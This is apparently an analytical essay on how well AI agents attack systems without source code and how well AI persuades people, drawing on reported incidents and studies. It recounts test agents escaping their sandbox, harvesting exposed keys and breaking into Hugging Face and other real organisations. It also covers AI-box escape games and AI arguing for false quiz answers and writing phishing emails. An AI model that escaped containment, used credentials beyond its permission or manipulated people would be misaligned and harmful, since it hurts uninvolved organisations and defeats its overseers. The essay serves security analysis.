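Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM 5.3 scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Holding back a model such as Mythos Preview therefore gives defenders months of extra time. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM 5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM 5.3's developer, Z.ai. But people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its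 safeguards anyway.

The costs of these projects are surprisingly similar, although the AI had different material to work with:

| Target | What the AI had | What it achieved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Source code | Full control for a user with limited access, through 948 flaws | About $1,280 per flaw |
| Windows kernel | Compiled programs from before and after a fix | Full control for an ordinary user, through 8 flaws | About $2,000 per flaw |
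| Firefox | The released version and public fixes | Reading files on a visitor's computer, in 6 versions | About $1,000 per version |
| Chrome | Similar public information | No success | About $100,000 in total |

The tasks are too different for a ranking. Still, an organisation that runs Linux or Windows has to assume that an attacker with an ordinary account on one of its machines could afford an exploit that gives full control of that machine.

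### Where a copy stops helping

These prices cover only developing an exploit. As Xiao and colleagues point out, a real attacker also has to find suitable targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

A try in a laboratory also differs from a try against a real service. In the Firefox tests, each try was a session in which the model could read and write up to three million tokens (fragments of words) and run the program repeatedly. Mythos Preview triggered seven of the 18 Firefox flaws in all 50 of its sessions. The first input it wrote in a session may still have failed, and a real service that stays down after a crash may allow only one attempt.

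Practice on an exact copy can get around this problem. In the Windows test, the researchers ran each submitted exploit on a fresh virtual machine, so the eight successful ones worked on a machine the model had never touched.

The value of practice depends on how closely the copy matches the target. The fresh machines in the Windows test ran the same version of Windows as the machines used for development. Owners of real machines choose different settings, which an attacker can't learn from a copy. For example, the two Linux exploits that Carlini and colleagues explain in detail need a permission that is off by default and disabled on most well-secured machines. An attacker could perfect either exploit on a test machine and still fail against a target with stricter settings.

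If a company runs its application only on its own servers, attackers have no copy to practise on, and the company can fix a flaw without revealing the change. Attackers can still practise on the application's open-source parts, but they have to learn about the company's own code from the live service.

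## Running systems that AI agents could see only from outside

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a service that ran only on its owner's servers, although nobody had asked them to attack it.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) recounts an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The attack came from inside OpenAI, which was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on the ExploitGym benchmark with the usual safeguards switched off.

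The agents left their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a software package service. Once they had internet access, they guessed that Hugging Face might store solutions to the test and went looking for them, according to OpenAI (2026).

Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, spread over four and a half days. They sorted these into about 6,280 groups of related actions, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 700 agents that took part.

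OpenAI's later technical report says that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appear to relate to cybersecurity benchmarks.

OpenAI concluded that advanced models can find and exploit new attack paths "in real-world systems without source-code access". That would be bad news for any company that relies on keeping its code secret. But the incident may not show this, because the agents had several other sources of knowledge about Hugging Face, possibly including the code itself.

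### What the agents knew about their target

Hugging Face's *Dataset viewer documentation* describes the service that displays the contents of datasets on the site, and links to a public copy of its code. The agents appear to have attacked this service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intrusion began in dataset processing, and OpenAI's report calls the affected machines dataset server workers.

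The agents had internet access, so they could have read the published code, and the models may also have seen it in training. It is unclear whether the agents did read it, and the version on Hugging Face's servers may have been different. At most, then, OpenAI's phrase can mean that the agents worked without this service's source code, not that they had no way to get it.

Agents had also used Hugging Face before. On 13 May, during a training run, one of them searched the site for a missing file, using an exposed access key (a long string that works like a password for programs). On 26 May, other agents found six more exposed keys and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity is connected to the July intrusion. However, it trained the research model while agents had this unintended internet access, so the model may have learned to look for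 exposed keys.

Information about a similar flaw was also public. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI Huggingface attack*, a post on LessWrong, reports that a human security researcher had left experiments on Hugging Face with the same general kind of flaw that the agents later used to run commands. People had reported such flaws through a bug-bounty programme, but Hugging Face had only partly fixed them. The post does not establish whether the agents saw the experiments. If they did, they had something close to a description of the flaw.

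The exposed keys are much better documented. On 10 July, an agent found keys to 14 users' accounts in a public dataset on Hugging Face itself. It checked that the keys allowed uploads and passed them on to other agents. Forlini (2026) recounts in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents also got into four accounts on four other services. They used one of these accounts to relay traffic and another to store data. They gained a base outside OpenAI by taking over an application that a customer ran on the cloud platform Modal and that anyone could reach without a password.

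The 14 keys belonged to ordinary users, so they did not give the agents access to Hugging Face's internal systems. With the keys, the agents could still upload datasets and see how the service processed them. An outsider can learn a lot about how a service works from this kind of feedback, much more than from the crashes that the Stanford team relied on in 2014.

The first successful attack on the service came roughly 19 hours after the discovery of the first working keys. It exploited a flaw that made a worker return its own internal files, including its source code and passwords and keys for Hugging Face's production systems. Later that day, an agent exploited the flaw that let it run commands. By then the agents already had the source code, whether or not they had read the public copy. The published accounts do not establish that the agents used this code to find the second flaw.

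Most of the 700 agents never had to work without a description, either, because agents posted their findings on an improvised message board, where others could pick up keys and techniques for their own sessions. After one agent had exposed the internal files, agents in separate tests reproduced that attack. A GPT-5.6 agent also reproduced the attack that ran commands. Only the few agents that made the discoveries can count as blind in any sense, since the rest had detailed help from other agents.

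### How blind was the attack?

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of recovered actions on each day. Set beside the events in OpenAI's report, the numbers show how the agents' knowledge grew:

| Day in July | Recovered actions | What the agents gained |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | Internet access and a base outside OpenAI |
| 10 | 1,135 | Keys to 14 users' accounts |
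| 11 | 7,677 | The service's source code and production keys, then the ability to run commands |
| 12 | 3,892 | Administrator access to internal systems, and private datasets |
| 13 | 1,130 | Access to private source code repositories |

The agents took 4,914 of the recorded actions, or 28%, before the day they first broke into the service. They used most of these to leave OpenAI's network and set up a base. The actions on 10 July, which noze labels reconnaissance, make up only 6% of the total. But the investigators worked mainly from logs on the outside base and from Hugging Face's records, so the figures leave out any reading and thinking the agents did elsewhere.

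The agents began with only outside access to the live service, though they apparently could have obtained its source code easily. They didn't know the details of this particular installation, such as its settings, its passwords and the layout of the network behind it. They learned all of that by looking around after they had broken in. They went from running commands on one worker to having administrator access across several systems in under 13 hours.

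OpenAI's conclusion may well be right, since GPT-5.3-Codex had already done well on CVE-Bench without any source code. But the intrusion is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it first seems. To show that agents can break into a service without its code, someone would have to test them on an application whose code had never been public and whose users had left no keys exposed.

In conclusions reposted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said that "the individual weaknesses were familiar" and that a capable human could have exploited them. It listed unsafe processing of datasets, overly broad access rights, and keys that stayed valid for too long. The agents stood out for the number of things they tried. Most of their actions achieved nothing, but they kept switching to new approaches and returning to old leads. Small chances of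 success add up over thousands of tries, as in the search of OpenBSD, and these agents could also learn from earlier failures.

All this activity also exposed the attack. Hugging Face uses AI models to sort through security alerts, and they flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals. The attack still ran through a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. The agents seem to have avoided breaking things. According to Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, whenever an agent sent a destructive command to the cloud system, it requested only a simulation.

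### Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. It examined 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

The models could reach the internet because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Each task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. When the models came across real systems, they mostly assumed these were part of the exercise.

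In one test, the fictional company's name happened to match the web address of a real company. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company's network, found the real company online and attacked that instead. Starting with little more than a name, the model obtained passwords and keys and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

The internal research model in another test also failed to reach its intended target. It scanned about 9,000 other systems on the internet and got into one company's application. The company had left open a page meant for its programmers that displayed login details, and the application also had a well-known type of flaw. The model stopped when it identified the system as real.

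As a crude estimate, an untargeted attacker would get into one system in 9,000, or about 0.011%. At that rate, the attacker would have a 63% chance of getting into at least one of another 9,000 systems. But this estimate rests on a single success, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The model also stopped after one break-in, and it must have looked only briefly at most of the systems it scanned. An agent that studied each of them for a day would surely find more.

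The remaining case, involving Claude Mythos 5, comes closest to the strictest sense of blindness. The model published a malicious software package in a public registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package in the hour or so before the registry removed it. One of them belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The model collected that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

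Mythos 5 did not know that this company existed when it published the package. It did not target the company, study its software or exploit a new flaw in its code. The company's scanner fetched the package and ran it, so the model needed to know no more about that machine than the sender of an extraterrestrial "Trojan horse" would know about computers on Earth. However, the method could not have been aimed at a chosen organisation. The package was meant for the fictional company but reached fifteen others instead.

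According to Anthropic, the models used basic techniques in all three cases, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login, and "did not find or exploit any complex vulnerabilities". These models are among the most capable in the world at finding new flaws when they have a copy of the program, but these runs did not require that skill.

Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but this is not a success rate, because in most runs the model presumably never attacked a real system. Anthropic does not say how many runs attacked a real system and failed, which is needed to calculate the success rate.

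### Agents and professionals on a university network

Accidents like these have no control group, but *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared agents and people on the same live network, with its owner's permission. The network belonged to a large university and had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections. Ten security professionals took part, along with six existing agents and a new one, ARTEMIS, which assigns work to as many sub-agents as it needs and checks their findings before reporting them.

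ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were correct. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 for a professional. The existing agents did worse than most of the professionals, even though some ran on equally strong models. How the researchers organised the agent therefore mattered a good deal, as it did for the teams of GPT-4 agents.

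Large networks suit an agent because no person can study 8,000 machines closely in a working day or two. ARTEMIS listed what it found and had sub-agents follow several leads at once, while a person had to choose one. It also got into an outdated server that the professionals could not open because their modern web browsers showed a warning and refused to connect. ARTEMIS worked from the command line, so it could ignore the warning.

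The agent's failures came from misreading or missing parts of the target's output. It had trouble with tasks that required clicking through a graphical interface, so it missed a serious flaw that most of the professionals found. It also sometimes reported that a default password had worked when the server had sent it back to the login page. An agent with a copy of the program could have checked this privately, but this one had only the server's reply to go on.

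The ranking is based on one network and ten professionals, so another group might have finished in a different order. The university's technical staff knew about the test and let through activity they might otherwise have blocked, so a real intruder would have had to do more to avoid detection. ARTEMIS used models from 2025, and current ones would probably do better, at least at reading screens.

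### Bug bounties

Companies also let agents test their live services through bug-bounty programmes. In June 2025, an AI system from the security company XBOW reached first place on the American leaderboard of HackerOne, the largest platform for such programmes. Waisman (2025) says in XBOW's *The road to Top 1* that the system, like any outside researcher, had no inside knowledge of its targets.

This is better evidence on secret code than the Hugging Face intrusion, because many of the targets were companies' private applications. XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports by then. The companies had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303 reports as valid, together 41% of the total. Another 158 reports were awaiting a decision. Of the rest, 208 described flaws that somebody else had already reported, and the companies judged 209 merely informative and 36 not applicable.

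The duplicates are evidence of XBOW's ability, since they are mostly real flaws that the system found from outside. They also show that human researchers had found many of the same flaws without the code. Most of the reports concerned well-known types of mistake in web applications. General knowledge of the mistakes programmers make was evidently enough to find new examples in software the system had never seen.

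The system discovered a previously unknown flaw in a Palo Alto Networks remote-access product that was running on more than 2,000 machines. An unknown target can be partly familiar because it runs widely used products like this one. An attacker who found such a flaw while probing one company would have a way into many others.

XBOW sells its system, and a leaderboard rewards the number of reports as well as their quality. HackerOne requires human review of reports from automated tools, so employees checked each one before sending it. Without that review, the share of valid reports might have been lower. The record omits the services on which XBOW found nothing, so a company can't use it to estimate the chance that an agent would get into its own application.

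### Simulated networks

Real networks change from day to day, and their owners limit what testers may do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks instead. Its main exercise, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

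In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts and colleagues (2026) set the same limit on how much text several generations of models could read and write. GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. With ten times the allowance, the models got up to 59% further, and the best single run reached step 22. Extra tries barely helped GPT-4o in the AXE study, but they help much more when a model can use what it has already learned.

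In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the exercise, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. It failed to finish a second exercise, which imitates a power plant's control system. By July, according to OpenAI, the institute's tests showed that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain complex attacks over long periods.

The agents in these exercises start with access to the network, so the results concern what an attacker can do after getting in. The agents have to find out which machines exist, what runs on them and which passwords work. The designers put the weaknesses there on purpose, so a successful attack is always possible. Nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

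OpenAI argued that the Hugging Face incident shows that these abilities carry over to the real world. The incident partly supports this, since the agents moved through a real company's internal systems much as they do in the simulations. But Hugging Face noticed the agents and locked them out, and the simulations don't include defenders who do this.

### How much was new, and how much was left open

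The cases differ in what the agents knew when they started and in what finally let them in:

| Case | What the agents had at the start | What let them in |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Public documentation, internet access and apparently the service's published code | Two flaws in dataset processing, then exposed keys and broad access rights |
| Anthropic, the company with the shared name | A name | Basic weaknesses |
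| Anthropic, one of 9,000 systems | Nothing specific | Login details on an open page and a well-known type of flaw |
| Anthropic, the security company | Nothing at all | The company's scanner ran the model's package |
| ARTEMIS | A network to explore | Nine flaws, including one on an outdated server |
| XBOW | The addresses of live services | Mostly well-known types of mistake in web applications |

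The agents looked for something that people had left open, and they generally found it before they had to invent anything. None of the attacks resembles the thought experiment in which a superior mind works out an unseen program and writes a perfect exploit on the first try. Among the break-ins at named or chosen organisations, only the one at Hugging Face depended on flaws in the owner's own software that took much work to discover, and even there somebody had already reported similar flaws.

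Exposed passwords and keys helped the agents to reach Hugging Face, move around inside it and get into accounts on four other services. They also featured in at least two of Anthropic's three incidents. Kerckhoffs's rule relies on the key staying secret, but these agents often had the key and little else, and hiding the source code doesn't stop an attacker who can log in.

Keys also have a practical advantage over exploits for an agent working from outside. An exploit may depend on the exact version of a program, and a failed one may crash the service. The agent can tell from the reply whether a key works, and trying a wrong one has almost no downside. It can also search thousands of public pages for keys without sending the target a single request. The target's owner can't prevent this by fixing the software, because the keys may be in somebody else's dataset, as they were at Hugging Face.

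Learning about the target took up a large share of the work wherever anyone recorded it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed about 19 hours to get from the first working keys to the first flaw. Anthropic's research model looked at about 9,000 systems to find one that it could enter. In The Last Ones, an agent has to keep learning about new machines throughout. This work is expensive when people do it, and they get tired, but an agent can do it for $18 an hour or less, and hundreds can do it at once. Agents still need knowledge of the specific target, but they can now get it cheaply if the target replies and they have enough time.

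These cases probably make agents look more successful than they are, because hardly anyone reports failed attacks. The Hugging Face intrusion is famous because it worked. OpenAI mentions that its agents also attempted "a variety of other unsuccessful exploitation activities", but doesn't say how many. Nobody knows how many companies XBOW's system or a criminal's agent has examined without result.

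Successful attacks can go unreported too. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic itself learned of the incidents only in late July, when it reviewed its records. A criminal group that broke into a company in the same way would have no reason to tell anyone.

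## Persuading people instead of breaking software

The agents in those incidents often got in with passwords and keys that people had left exposed. An attacker who finds none can still ask an employee for one. Employees already know how to get into the systems they use, so an AI that persuaded one to help might need to know almost nothing about the software.

One argument for targeting people is that they are more alike than programs are. Two employees usually share a language, manners and much of their psychology, while two programs that do the same job may have nothing in common inside. Language models also learn far more about people in general than about any one company's private code, because they are trained on enormous amounts of human writing. Conversation gives constant feedback as well. The Stanford team's attempts revealed only whether the server had crashed, while a single reply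 from a person can reveal what they doubt, what they want and whom they report to.

However, a person can say no, consult a colleague or end the conversation, whereas a flawed program simply processes the input that exploits it. Many people don't have the access that the attacker wants, and some will never talk to the AI. Someone who has turned down one odd request will probably be warier of the next, and may warn the rest of the office.

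### The AI-box games

People had suggested to Yudkowsky that a dangerous AI would be safe inside a sealed computer with a single text channel to its programmers, because the programmers could always refuse to release it. He replied that a far more intelligent AI would make them want to release it. In 2002 he turned this disagreement into a bet, using what he called the AI-box game. One person plays the AI and another plays a gatekeeper, and they talk by text for at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to let the AI out.

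Yudkowsky wrote down detailed rules after the first two games, though he says he had followed the AI's side of them from the start. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character, but has to keep talking. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can declare that the AI has supplied one, and decides how any test of the cure turns out.

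Some of these rules make the AI's task easier than it would be in a company. There is only one gatekeeper, who has full authority to release the AI and may not ask friends or a committee for advice. Other rules make it harder. The AI player is human, may have only two hours, and can win only through an open and voluntary release. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, a player describes losing a lot of time on the details of an imaginary invention, which the gatekeeper's engineers checked and accepted. The player says that accepting the invention would have been much like letting the AI out in real life, but it didn't count under the rules.

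Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. He would have owed them $10 and $20 if they had kept him in, but both let him out. Other people then offered to play for thousands of dollars, although they seemed to him more curious than convinced that nothing could persuade them. He played three more games, won the first, lost the next two and stopped.

*I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two more games, both won by Tuxedage, once by keeping the AI in as the gatekeeper and once by getting out as the AI player. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the gatekeeper let the AI out. Including Yudkowsky's five games, the AI player got out in five of eight.

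The 63% success rate in these games is not a reliable estimate of the true rate. The players chose themselves, and people whose games were unmemorable have little reason to write about them. Some gatekeepers already believed that a superintelligence could talk its way out, which may have weakened their resolve or given them a motive to help prove the point. Even if Yudkowsky's five games were a random sample, his three wins would be compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%.

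Yudkowsky's rules also forbid both players to reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. He wanted to stop sceptics from reading a transcript and deciding that they would have resisted. Secrecy also lets the players use personal arguments that they would never make in public. But it prevents outsiders from checking whether the gatekeeper gave in to an argument, a private favour or a wish to publicise the danger. A trusted third person could read the transcript and report only why the gatekeeper gave in.

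If the reports are honest, the games show that conversation over a text channel can change the mind of someone who has firmly decided to refuse. One real release is enough to show this, and the first two gatekeepers had said they couldn't imagine giving in. The games don't show how often ordinary staff would give in, and Yudkowsky calls them "strictly anecdotal evidence".

### AI against expert persuaders

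Larger trials use actual AI models and people who didn't volunteer to act as guards. The most demanding of them, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The best human persuaders could win £1,000, and the debaters helped choose the topics and got about eight paid hours to prepare. The table shows how far each group raised agreement compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI raised it.

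| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters were coached for about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. Across the first two experiments, the best human persuader had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's average.

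The AI's advantage came largely from its speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to a similar length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell which were false.

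An AI's writing speed helps it most when someone will read for a quarter of an hour, as these paid participants did. It helps less with a busy employee who answers a message between meetings. On that evidence, an AI limited to short messages might persuade any one employee only about as well as a skilled human would, but it could write to thousands of employees at once.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading is reassuring for elections but matters much less for security, because an attacker may need someone's cooperation for only a minute.

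### From opinions to actions

Attackers need people to act, and people who agree with a proposal often don't act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to act, using 14,779 British adults and petitions from real organisations. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

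The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between opinion change and signatures was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, both indistinguishable from zero. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause. Signatures came mainly from existing supporters, so the AI was mostly getting people to do something they had no objection to.

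This comes close to what an attacker wants in one respect, since people gave personal details to a website after an AI urged them to. But the petitions were genuine, and signing took almost no effort. An employee who knows that passwords are secret is more like a cause's opponents than its supporters. In the first experiment, participants could also do a tedious task, clicking up to 100 times to raise 3 pence per click for charity. The AI persuaded them to make only 2.3 extra clicks on average, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when one of the eight causes was excluded.

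The difference between AI and people was larger for donations. In the last of their four experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, compared with 21.3 pence for Claude Opus 4.6. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

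Attackers also usually have to persuade people of something false. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a quiz that paid participants for correct answers. Each question had two answers, and a persuader argued by chat for the right or the wrong one. The human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they argued for.

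When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% when a human argued for it. The gap of about ten points is more informative than the 45.7% itself, because some people would have answered wrongly without any persuasion. Even with the AI free to lie and only a little money to lose, quiz takers still chose the right answer more than half the time.

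Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not. Each quiz taker received both honest and dishonest advice, and Liu and colleagues suggest that people complied less once they had seen that the AI was unreliable. An attacker who has to persuade the same person several times may face the same problem.

An AI can't assume that what persuades one group of people will persuade another. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to the model about a policy, an investment or a food supplement, and others read cards that argued for one side. Results in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, while Britain and the United States differed from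 each other in fewer than half. The tasks differed slightly between countries, which may explain some of this.

The model's effect also depended on the subject. On investments, it changed both people's beliefs and their willingness to stake part of their bonus. On supplements, it changed beliefs but had no significant effect on either of the two actions measured. Telling the model to manipulate people did not reliably make it more effective. With that instruction, 30.3% of its replies about policies contained manipulative elements, compared with 8.8% when the researchers gave it only a hidden goal, but the two versions were about equally effective on that subject.

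A pleasant manner is not enough to make people act either. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments that varied a chatbot's emotional language and personality in conversations about charity. These variations changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

### What personal details add

Knowing about the particular target often multiplied an attacker's success against software. The equivalent in persuasion is knowing a person's age, job, opinions and colleagues, and several studies have tested how much that helps.

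The largest study found that personalisation adds little to an AI's persuasiveness. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Some versions were given the person's existing opinion and the reasons for it, and others were trained further on data that also included details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on average, and no method added more than one point. A model simply told to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, so the average gain from personalisation was about 5% of that.

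Talking with GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points. Feedback from conversation therefore increased persuasion roughly seven to eight times as much as knowing about the person beforehand. One likely reason is that people reveal their views as they talk, so a model that starts without personal details soon gets the ones that matter.

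A much smaller study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), seemed at first to find the opposite. In it, 900 people took part in short online debates against GPT-4 or another person. In some debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with these details than against a human without them. When GPT-4 lacked the details too, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could have been chance. Human debaters did no better when they had the details.

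The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal details than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). The estimated gain in odds is 48.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9% to a gain of 127.6%, so the study is compatible with either no benefit from personal details or a very large one. Hackenburg and colleagues had over 80 times as many participants, so their small figure is the better guide for political conversations.

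An attacker who guesses at personal details also risks getting them wrong, which may make the message less persuasive than a general one. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people short charity appeals that matched their age, gender, politics and religion, appeals written for somebody with different characteristics, or general ones. They ran two experiments with about 650 people each. One found a benefit from matching, and the other found a penalty for mismatching.

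There is still little research on this. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed had explicitly used personalisation. Most trials also last a few minutes, while people might use the same AI at work for months. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to seek advice from a model every day for five days. Several changes in how people dealt with the model came mainly from repeated contact rather than personalisation. But people with a personalised model sought advice and shared information differently, so the effects of repeated contact and personalisation can't be separated completely.

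### Phishing emails

A phishing message is made to look as if it comes from someone trustworthy, so that the recipient will open a link or give something away. Unlike a political argument, it works only if the recipient believes it is genuine, so personal details may matter more.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States to judge AI-written phishing emails. The emails drew on four levels of information, from only the name of the person's workplace to details of their duties, a colleague and a shared project. Participants knew that all the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

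Each extra level of personalization made the emails only 2.40 points more convincing on a 100-point scale, but it raised the odds of a person choosing to open the link by 28%. Over the three steps from the lowest to the highest level, the odds multiply by 1.28³, or about 2.1. If, hypothetically, 10% of people would open the link in the least personal email, about 19% would open it in the most personal one.

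This effect is larger than in the political trials, but smaller than the twelvefold gain GPT-4 got from a description of a software flaw in one early test. An outsider might achieve less, because the participants had supplied the details themselves, so the model had accurate facts. An attacker would have to find those facts and would get some wrong. Even with accurate facts, the model sometimes wrote things that didn't fit, and participants said incorrect or vague details made them suspicious.

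Other research supports this. Francia and colleagues report that in an earlier study, SpearSim, participants who had more information about their targets when writing messages deceived more recipients than those who had very little. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated 35 AI-written emails, and the more personal an email seemed, the less suspicious they found it. The correlation was −0.49, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This doesn't prove that personal details made people less suspicious, because people who already believed an email may have judged it more personal.

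Ratings and stated intentions don't measure how often people would actually click. People in a survey know they are looking for deception, which should make them more careful than they are at work, but they also lose nothing by saying they would open a link. These effects bias the results in opposite directions, and a survey can't show which is larger. The comparison between more and less personal messages is more trustworthy than the share of people who say they would click.

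### From a click to a break-in

Even a real click is only one step towards access. A simple way to write the chance that an attacker gets in by persuading one person is

P(access) = P(person engages) × P(person agrees) × P(person has the access) × P(nothing else stops it),

where each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose, with invented figures, that these are 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The result is 0.003, or 0.3%. If personal details doubled the chance that the person agrees, the total would rise to only 0.6%.

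The AI-box rules set every factor except the second to one, because the gatekeeper has to talk, has sole power to release the AI and can't ask anyone else. The paid trials also bring the first factor close to one, since people who have signed up for a conversation will usually take part. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that such engagement is hard to reproduce outside a paid study, and that login and verification systems may stop an AI from reaching its targets. They also tested only strangers, who may be less persuasive than a colleague the listener already trusts.

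An organisation has most control over the last factor. If a sensitive action needs two people's approval, the attacker has to persuade both. If an account can open only a few files, an employee who gives it to an attacker does limited damage. Limiting file access protects less against an attacker who can also exploit software, because some AI-written exploits turn an ordinary account into full control of a machine. The attacker could persuade someone to hand over an account, then use such an exploit.

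As with software, an attacker who doesn't mind which organisation they get into has much better odds. At a 0.3% success rate per person, an attacker who approached 1,000 people at unconnected organisations would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. The chance would be lower with 1,000 employees of one company, because the first person to report the message could protect all the others.

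Criminals use this method on a large scale. Francia and colleagues cite 1,003,924 phishing attacks recorded by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, in the first quarter of 2025, or about 11,000 a day. Phishing and related impersonation make up a large share of complaints to the FBI. Among those complaints, the highest median losses come from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as someone such as an executive or a supplier. An attacker who can persuade an employee to send money may not need to break into a computer.

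Reports of successful break-ins are more mixed. The American telecommunications company Verizon publishes a yearly analysis of data breaches. According to Francia and colleagues' summary of the 2026 edition, the exploitation of software flaws plays a growing part, while attacks on people remain a major concern. Such reports are hard to compare because some count complaints and others count attempts or confirmed breaches.

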